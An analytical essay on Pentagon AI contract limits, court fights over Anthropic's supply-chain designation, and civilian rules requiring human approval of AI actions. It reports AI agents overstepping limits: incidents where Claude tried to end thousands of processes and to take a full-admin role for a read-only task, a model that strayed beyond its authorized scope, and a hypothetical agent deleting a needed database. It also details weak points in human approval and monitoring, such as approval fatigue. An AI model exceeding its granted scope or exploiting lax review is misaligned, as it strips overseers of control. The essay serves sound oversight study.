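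Suppose the Pentagon wants a drone that uses a language model to choose which vehicles to attack in a ten-kilometre square, without human supervision. Anthropic's policy forbids this whatever the directive says. "Any lawful use" would allow it if the attack is lawful and the drone passes the senior reviews. OpenAI's clause leads to nearly the same result, because it restricts the Pentagon only where a law or one of the Pentagon's own rules requires human control.

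Directive 3000.09 may never require human control, because its standard is appropriate human judgment, which the United States distinguishes from control. A court might read "human control" broadly enough to include appropriate human judgment. Otherwise, the clause would add little for conventional weapons. It would have more effect on nuclear weapons, because American policy calls for a human in the loop for those.

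A limit that depends on the customer's rules can also become stricter without a new negotiation. The Senate committee's bill would require operators to be able to supervise every autonomous weapon. If that became law, a court could well treat it as a requirement of human control. OpenAI's limit would then cover more weapons, while Anthropic's would stay the same.

On surveillance, the Pentagon accepted wording that names the forbidden use. OpenAI's amendment covers commercially purchased data, which was Amodei's main worry. The Pentagon may have conceded little, since OpenAI reports that the department already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. The words "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" also give the Pentagon some discretion.

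To back up its contract, OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own filters and monitoring (its "safety stack"), and has security-cleared staff working with the government. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is true of a drone with no radio link, but a connected drone could in principle send images to a distant server and receive a target in return. OpenAI's filters might detect such use. OpenAI therefore has better means of noticing a breach than Anthropic had, although its contract forbids less.

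### Whether the citation of the directive is fixed

The contract's next sentence cites Directive 3000.09 "(dtd 25 January 2023)" and requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. OpenAI says that because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", use of its models must meet current standards even if those laws and policies change. OpenAI executive Katrina Mulligan wrote that the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

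Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published wording does not freeze the law at signing. They read "all lawful purposes" as referring to the law at the time of use. They note that savings banks in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) had promised to comply with "all applicable statutes", and the Supreme Court held that this included later statutes. Parties who want to freeze the law at signing normally use an explicit clause, and the published text has none. They also read the dated sentence as only describing the directive, without creating a duty.

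Some of the precedents they cite support their argument less than they suggest. In one, a railway had given a couple free passes for life, and the Court let it stop honouring them because Congress had since banned such passes. That case shows that a new prohibition overrides an old contract, whereas OpenAI's critics fear that the Pentagon will permit more than it did in 2023. A contract can forbid things that the law allows, as Anthropic's did, without taking any power from Congress. The Pentagon could also have promised to keep following the 2023 directive after replacing it, just as a builder can agree to follow an old edition of a safety code. Enforcing that promise against the government might be difficult, but the main problem for OpenAI is that the published text does not contain it.

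The clause on human control has no date, so it most likely changes with the Pentagon's policy. Because the sentence on testing cites the directive by date, a court might hesitate to treat the reference as mere description. At most, though, the date preserves the duty to test, not the directive's requirement of appropriate human judgment or its senior reviews, which the sentence doesn't mention. OpenAI published only what it called the relevant language, and an unpublished clause could change this interpretation.

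Within months, Trump ordered an update of the directive. If the Pentagon doesn't publish the new version, the limit on OpenAI's models could change without the public knowing.

### The June memorandum on suppliers

Two clauses in NSPM-11, the memorandum that ordered the update, are directly relevant to suppliers that want to limit how the government uses their models. The memorandum does not name Anthropic or contain the phrase "any lawful use".

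Section 2(c) of the White House memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American personnel depend for their missions. Companies must also be unable to disable, degrade or materially modify such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It is unclear whether the exception for approval applies to all of these abilities or only to the ability to modify. Either way, the clause covers what a company is able to do, whether or not it has done it or wants to.

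It is hard to say whether Anthropic's old terms would fail this test. A promise about permitted uses does not let a company shut off its model, and Anthropic had no access to Claude Gov once the Pentagon had deployed it. But a model trained to refuse certain tasks could prevent some uses without anyone intervening.

OpenAI's published terms look harder to reconcile with section 2(c). The company keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, can update the filters, and can presumably switch off a model it runs in its own cloud. If the clause lets the government approve all the powers it lists, the Pentagon may have approved OpenAI's when it signed. If the clause lets the government approve only modifications, OpenAI would have to give up some control over a system that missions depend on.

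Section 3(b) applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. Agency heads "shall direct" the termination of these companies' contracts, to the extent the law permits. They can terminate for default, which treats the contractor as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no breach. The rule also covers contracts on which the company is a subcontractor. Agencies may grant waivers of up to one year for needs such as testing or urgent operations, and must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

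The memorandum does not define what counts as a pattern. One refusal during negotiations would hardly be a repeated pattern, but insisting on the same limit in every contract might be. Section 2 also covers policies beyond access to AI systems, including rapid adoption and freedom from "ideological bias", so officials would have many grounds for finding a company's conduct inconsistent with it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from an American privacy group, dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights and privacy as lip service.

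### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the designations separately because a different court had jurisdiction over each. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation under section 3252 on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". On 8 April a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under section 4713, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The panel weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, against having judges manage the purchase of vital technology during a war.

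Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August and found for Anthropic on four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The government had justified its measures in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three measures Anthropic challenged. This justification relied on the idea that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after deployment. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but it still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, citing the company's criticism in the press.

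Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude. Immediately afterwards, his department was still seeking a contract and told the company "we are very close here". She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She did not require the Pentagon to accept the two limits, and MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her finding that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

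On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that its motives did not matter. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took this to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under that reading, a company can pose a risk without malice. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary and authorized by contract.

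Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates, and also cited past refusals. In the California case, the government had repeatedly raised refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem.

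The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because the two statutes set different tests. That explains how Anthropic could fall under one statute and not the other. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim. The difference between the statutes explains this less well, since the same secretary had made both designations during the same dispute.

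Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor". This overstates the effect because a secretary must still find a risk to national security and justify the measures taken. But any company that trains a model can shape what the model refuses to do, so the reading extends to Anthropic's competitors. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

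No decision on the petition was public by early December 2026. The designation under section 4713 therefore remains in effect, and contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

Michael was still criticizing Anthropic's terms on 20 November, the day after the company's stock market debut. In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that they forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those prohibitions go well beyond the two Anthropic defended in the negotiations. He may have meant the stricter commercial terms, which would matter to contractors that buy the ordinary product.

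### Who should set the limit

The Pentagon's best argument is that an elected president and the officers under him answer for how the country fights, while a company's executives do not. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, commanders would have to know which model was inside each system and how its maker interpreted words like "fully autonomous", and they might discover a disagreement during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over the lawful military uses of critical technology, because this creates uncertainty for operations.

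This is a good reason to want clear terms and more than one supplier, but a weaker reason to reject a limit that the Pentagon knew about from the start and had worked under for a year. Amodei said the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports, and he did not ask to approve operations. The proposed limit was much more like an advance agreement on the scope of a delegation than a requirement to approve each action. If the Pentagon still found it intolerable, it could buy from someone else, as it did on the day the deadline expired. The argument from democratic authority supports that choice, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop buying Claude for work unrelated to defence.

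The argument also depends on elected officials having decided what is lawful. For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's own directive decides much of this, so "any lawful use" lets the Pentagon set part of its own limit. A president can fairly claim a mandate to set that limit, but the public gets less protection than the word "lawful" suggests.

Anthropic's best argument is that a maker knows how its product fails. An engine manufacturer can refuse to certify an engine for a helicopter without claiming authority over where the helicopter flies. A language model's mistakes are harder to predict than an engine's, and officials who have never seen its training may underestimate them. If the maker declines a use, the government can still look for another product that works.

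Anthropic's knowledge was also limited, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and because a weapon's reliability depends on its sensors, targets and surroundings as well as its model. Pentagon tests of a whole weapon could show that it was more or less safe than the company assumed. Amodei did not say in his public statement what error rate or test result would satisfy him. Without such a threshold, a refusal based on the limits of today's technology can become permanent, even if the technology improves.

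The reliability argument also gives little support to the limit on surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its main objection was that surveillance could work too well under laws written before AI. In making that objection, the company was asking the Pentagon to accept its view of what the law should be. A company may refuse to sell for moral reasons, but its technical knowledge gives it no special authority over what the law should be.

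A contract could have met part of both arguments about weapons by suspending the prohibition once a weapon passed agreed tests, which Anthropic's engineers would help design and the Pentagon would run. Neither company's published wording contains such a term. Such a term would not have satisfied a department that rejected any supplier's limit on lawful use, but commanders would have known in advance when the limit would end.

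## Civilian rules against AI action without human approval

The contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI offered the Pentagon limited what it could use their models for. Other civilian rules require human approval before an AI system takes certain actions, or before people take certain actions on its advice. Their drafters have to settle much the same questions as the diplomats in Geneva, because a person can approve an action without deciding much about it.

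Chinese and Western scientists proposed that an AI system must never "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. This rule is one of five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Each red line forbids a kind of AI behaviour, either outright or unless a stated condition is met. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

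The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. For most of these systems, the Act does not require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

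OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, covers AI agents, which are models that act for a user, for instance by sending emails, buying things or running commands on a computer. It accepts that confirming every step would often be impractical, so the October 2025 version requires a "clear, mutually understood scope of autonomy shared between the assistant and the user". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added this rule in September 2025, comparing the agent to a consultant who works under a client's scope of work.

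| | Beijing statement | AI Act, two-person check | Model Spec, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person approves | Copying or improving itself, including building a system of similar or greater ability | One identification | A task, with its sub-goals and side effects |
| Who approves | A "human" | Two competent, trained people with authority | The user or developer |
| When | Not stated | After the match, before anyone acts on it | Before the work, and again if the agent needs a wider scope |
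| With what information | Not stated | Enough to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | A shared understanding of the scope |
| Within what limits | Not stated | That identification only | Tools, cost and time, with a shutdown timer |
| Who can stop it | Governments should have means to restrict dangerous models | The overseers | The user or developer, or the timer |

### What one approval covers

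The Beijing statement covers new AI systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies, so a developer can't avoid the rule by renaming the new model. But it does not settle how much one approval may cover. If an engineer approves a program that trains twenty models over a month, each partly designed by the one before, she has explicitly approved the whole series, although she could know almost nothing about the twentieth model at the time. Article 36 faced the same problem with the word "attack", which an army could interpret to cover a week's fighting. The requirement of "assistance" helps a little because it seems to exclude a process that runs without human involvement once approved, unless supplying it with computers counts as assistance.

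The words "be able to" make this red line much stricter than a rule about conduct. A model that always asked first would still cross it if it could copy itself without approval. To comply, a developer would have to make copying impossible without human involvement, perhaps by keeping the model's files where the model cannot reach them. The Model Spec instead restricts an agent's behaviour but not its abilities. It lists self-modification among the high-risk activities that an agent may not undertake unless applicable instructions explicitly authorize it.

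The AI Act's unit is a single identification, which is much smaller and clearer. However, the two people confirm only who someone is. Once they agree that the man on camera is the man in the database, the organisation may question him, follow him or refuse him entry. Article 14 does not require anyone to approve that step separately, though other laws may well require it.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a person approves a whole task. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The agent replies with a list that includes the dates, a hotel near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether to start. If the user agrees, the agent may make any booking that fits those terms. A product's design can also define what the agent may do. Someone who selects "auto-apply code" in a programming tool has authorized the agent to change the code without asking each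 time.

### Who approves, and what they know

The Beijing statement calls for human approval but does not require the approver to have any particular position or understanding. Under a literal reading, someone who stole a model could approve its copying. The scientists probably meant the developer's staff, and they wanted governments to register the most advanced models and training runs. A law based on the statement would have to specify who can give approval.

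Article 14 has the strictest knowledge requirements. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and halt it, and they must stay aware of automation bias. But like the core sentence of the Pentagon's directive, the article mainly requires designers to make proper oversight possible. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them. The two people who verify a match must work "separately", but Article 14 does not require them to consult separate evidence, so they may make the same mistake if both look at the same blurred image.

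EU or national lawmakers can drop the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Police and border guards are among the most likely users of remote biometric identification, so this exception could cover a large share of the matches the rule was meant to regulate.

The check is also not yet binding. Duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The December 2027 date applies to the uses that the Act lists, including biometric identification, and the August 2028 date applies to AI built into regulated products.

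Under the Model Spec, whoever gives the agent its task also approves its plan, and she may know little about the systems it will affect. OpenAI therefore expects the agent to resolve the most consequential uncertainties about her goals while they agree on the scope, and to warn her about side effects that are hard to reverse. In another example, a user asks the agent to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead so that she can recover them. This is sensible, but it means that most of her information comes from the agent whose plan she is approving.

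### Limits, and whether they hold

Of the three texts, the Model Spec has the closest equivalent to a scope of delegation. OpenAI suggests recording each scope in a structured form, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce and audit it. Every scope must include a timer. When it runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. The timer resembles the Pentagon's rule on time and area. If the agent passes work to other agents, they inherit the same limits and must obey a request to stop.

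The agent must stay within the scope even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. If it cannot finish the task, it must tell the user and ask for a wider scope. The fictional vehicle that took an unapproved detour to get a wounded soldier to hospital would have broken this rule. OpenAI evidently prefers that an agent sometimes fail to help rather than decide for itself when its limits no longer apply.

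OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the revision added clearer guidance on authorization and on supporting human oversight and correction. The rule on controlling side effects moved from the "root" level, which no user can change, to the "user" level. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi regrets this move because users can explicitly override user-level rules, though he also cites an AI model's view that users could already do much the same.

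None of the three texts ensures that a system will respect a human decision. The Beijing statement has no legal force, although Chinese officials reacted to it enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. IDAIS wants developers to demonstrate through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the lines. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would have them demonstrate this to their own country's authorities. OpenAI's document describes the company's aims, and OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the October revision, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized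 scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters story on a Wall Street Journal report.

### How people approve agents' actions

Some of the best public evidence on approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used it. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could let the agent run without asking. The approval figures cover all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, according to The Greek Courier's copy of the study (2026).

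New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, The Decoder reported. Among people with 750 or more sessions, the share was above 40 per cent, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent among people with ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does before it hands back to the user.

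Experienced users thus seem to move from approving each action to supervising with a veto, much as a Patriot crew does when it switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode. They may interrupt more often because they watch more skilfully. They may also do so because they no longer approve each action, and so can't refuse a bad one at the prompt.

A person who signed up after 19 September must have averaged more than four sessions a day to reach 750 by February, so the most experienced group consists of very heavy users. The study covers one company's product, and an approval rate does not measure how many approvals were mistakes.

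Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warned of "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are probably safe. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

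Auto mode, in which software reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It stopped 800 that a person had approved and let through only six that a person had stopped. But a filter that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this test. The testers might have been more careful at work, where their own code would be at risk, or less careful, because they knew during the test that someone was evaluating them.

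Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the work was, and an AI model graded the harm.

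These results matter for the AI Act's two-person check because adding a second reviewer does not help much if reviewers rarely look closely. If two reviewers each caught 13.6 per cent of errors and judged independently, together they would catch about 25 per cent. But comparing faces is a different task from reading commands, and trained officers may do far better.

Users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual actions. People may think harder about a plan. Plans may also leave more to disagree about, since a user can reject a safe plan because she wants the work done differently. OpenAI had already warned in its Model Spec that asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of confirming everything.

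On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, replacing a person's approval of each action with prior authorization and a software check. The company has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted work, and the figures are its own. Approval by software would hardly count as human under a rule that requires "explicit human approval", such as the Beijing red line. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on.

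### A cloud bill and a database that looks unused

Suppose a company spends $50,000 a month on rented computers and storage. On Friday evening a manager tells an agent to cut the bill by 20 per cent, or $10,000 a month, before Monday. She could write the authorization in three ways:

- An open goal: "Cut our cloud bill by 20 per cent before Monday."
- A bounded scope: "Until 8 a.m. on Monday, you may shut down idle servers and shrink oversized ones, up to 40 changes. Don't delete any data. Ask me before doing anything else. If I don't answer, leave it and tell me what you saved."
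- Approval of each action: "Find ways to cut the bill by 20 per cent before Monday. Show me every change and wait for my yes or no."

By Saturday night the agent has found $8,500 in server savings. It then finds a database that costs $1,800 a month and has had no connections for 60 days. The finance department opens it once a quarter to prepare a tax return and will need it next week. Deleting the database would also delete its backups.

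With the open goal, the agent can delete the database and report savings of $10,300. It has done what the manager asked within the time she gave. A more careful agent would make a copy or ask first, and OpenAI's rules on side effects support this, but her instruction does not require either. She has not really decided to delete the database, because she did not know it existed. The agent has failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, because it responded to a count of connections rather than the company's need for its records.

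Even the figure of 20 per cent is open to interpretation. The manager wants the monthly rate of spending to fall by that much from now on. If half the month's money had been spent by the middle of the month, an agent that thought she meant this month's invoice would need to cut the remaining spending by 40 per cent.

The bounded scope does not allow the agent to delete the database. The agent messages the manager on Saturday night, gets no reply, and leaves the database alone. On Monday it reports savings of 17 per cent, short of the target. Unlike a Patriot crew, the company can wait until Monday, since keeping the database costs about $60 a day and one call to finance will establish whether anyone needs it.

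The scope protected the database because the manager had ruled out deleting data. Her other limits would not have protected it if she had allowed the agent to delete "any database with no connections for 60 days", because the agent could have deleted it while working in the right accounts, before the deadline and well within the permitted number of changes. That description would have fitted a database used once a quarter, much as the Patriot's description of an anti-radiation missile fitted a descending Tornado. A 100-day threshold would have saved this database but not one that the auditors open once a year.

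If the manager approves each action, she might get 120 requests over the weekend, most of them for small server changes. Request 97 reads: "Delete unused database? Saves $1,800 a month." She is at dinner and taps yes. Unlike in the other two versions, she has approved this particular deletion, but her only evidence is the agent's conclusion that nobody uses the database. She could have judged the request much better if it had given the date of last use, named finance as the owner and warned that deletion was permanent. With six requests like that instead of 120 short ones, she might well have refused.

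Two of the internal incidents that Anthropic reports suggest that such mistakes are plausible. In one, during a long session, Claude tried to end processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In the other, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked both attempts. The second incident shows a risk of relying on a written scope, because an agent that can grant permissions may be able to acquire powers that the scope was meant to withhold.

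### How far the comparison with weapons holds

Researchers already apply terms from the weapons debate to civilian systems. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) applies them to drone swarms that help rescuers after a disaster. Longo uses both "meaningful human control" and "meaningful human judgment", a phrase that combines Article 36's "meaningful" with the Pentagon's "judgment". He argues that a human in the loop is not enough, because people must be able to understand, contest and answer for what the system does. In his account, organisations turn principles into procedures and then into prompts on an operator's screen. The operator keeps formal responsibility but can lose any practical chance to interrupt or disagree.

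Rescue drones suit the comparison with weapons better than an AI agent in a company's cloud account, which has much less in common with a weapon. The project behind Longo's report develops drone swarms for both soldiers and first responders, and both groups search an area with sensors under time pressure. Because the report is a critical literature review, it shows that the concepts can apply in both settings but does not measure whether they improve decisions.

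*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) extends meaningful human control to civilian AI and sorts tasks by risk. AI may decide routine matters such as data entry by itself. People must supervise it in moderately risky tasks such as content moderation, and they make the final decision when it helps control a surgical robot. The scheme is simple enough to use, but it can miss a dangerous action within a routine task. In the cloud example, cutting a bill is routine, yet one of the 120 actions could destroy the company's tax records. A rule that sorted individual actions by risk would catch the deletion more reliably than one that sorted whole tasks.

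"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is vague, but a commander who exercises that judgment must also obey the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, which define what she must judge. No single body of law does this for a civilian manager who approves an AI system's actions. Data protection law may cover some of her records, and contracts may cover others. The law of agency deals with people who exceed the authority they were given, but it developed around human agents. If a civilian rule requires only "human approval", there may be no other law that determines what the approver must check, so the drafters have to specify it.

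An AI agent can also take a much wider range of actions than a radar-hunting munition. The munition can search, dive or abort, and its commander can describe in a few lines what it may attack. An agent with access to a company's computers can write programs, send messages, spend money and start other agents, and nobody can list everything it should not do. The manager's bounded scope instead lists what the agent may do, which is easier, but the agent will then sometimes stop before a useful step that she would have allowed.

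Harmless actions can also combine into a harmful one. On Saturday the agent might propose deleting an old backup because the original database still exists. On Sunday it might propose deleting the database because nobody uses it. A manager who considers each request separately could find both reasonable, approve them and lose the data. Anthropic acknowledges a related limit in its February study. For agents that its customers had built, it could analyse only individual actions, not reconstruct how they fitted together. A strike can also be part of a larger sequence, but its harm is usually much easier to see in the strike itself.

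The most serious challenge to the comparison comes from the weapons literature. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) examines language-model agents that might combine battlefield data or help manage a battle. Older systems follow goals and conditions that engineers set beforehand, but a commander could tell one of these agents to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The agent would then break the order into smaller goals, choose which sensors to use, decide when it had enough information and change its priorities as the situation developed. Armed forces want such agents because they take the initiative and interpret orders, but Davidovic argues that these features make human judgment ineffectual in the parts of an operation where the agents work. She concludes that some of these uses are incompatible with context-appropriate human judgment and control.

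She does not claim that armies already rely on such systems for this work, and she limits her conclusion to certain lethal uses. But part of her reasoning also applies to the cloud agent. A person who authorizes a machine in advance is supposed to have settled what it may do. If the agent interprets that person's words, it makes part of that decision itself. This is a reason to be cautious about applying lessons from older weapons such as the Patriot, whose software misclassified the Tornado but did not reinterpret its orders.

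OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Following every instruction to the letter would also cause problems, as the open goal showed. According to Infobae, the revised document says a model that compares job offers may rely on preferences the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets her correct them. The cloud agent could likewise state on Friday that it takes "20 per cent" to mean the monthly rate and "unused" to mean no connections for 60 days.

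Davidovic's objection is weaker where something other than the agent enforces the limit. If the manager gives the agent an account that cannot delete databases or change its own permissions, the agent cannot delete this one, however it interprets her instructions. The objection is stronger when the agent prepares the information for a human decision, as it would in Davidovic's battlefield examples. By the time the manager reads "unused database", the agent has already interpreted 60 days without a connection to mean that nobody needs it. To check that, she would need a source the agent had not interpreted, such as the full access log or someone in finance.
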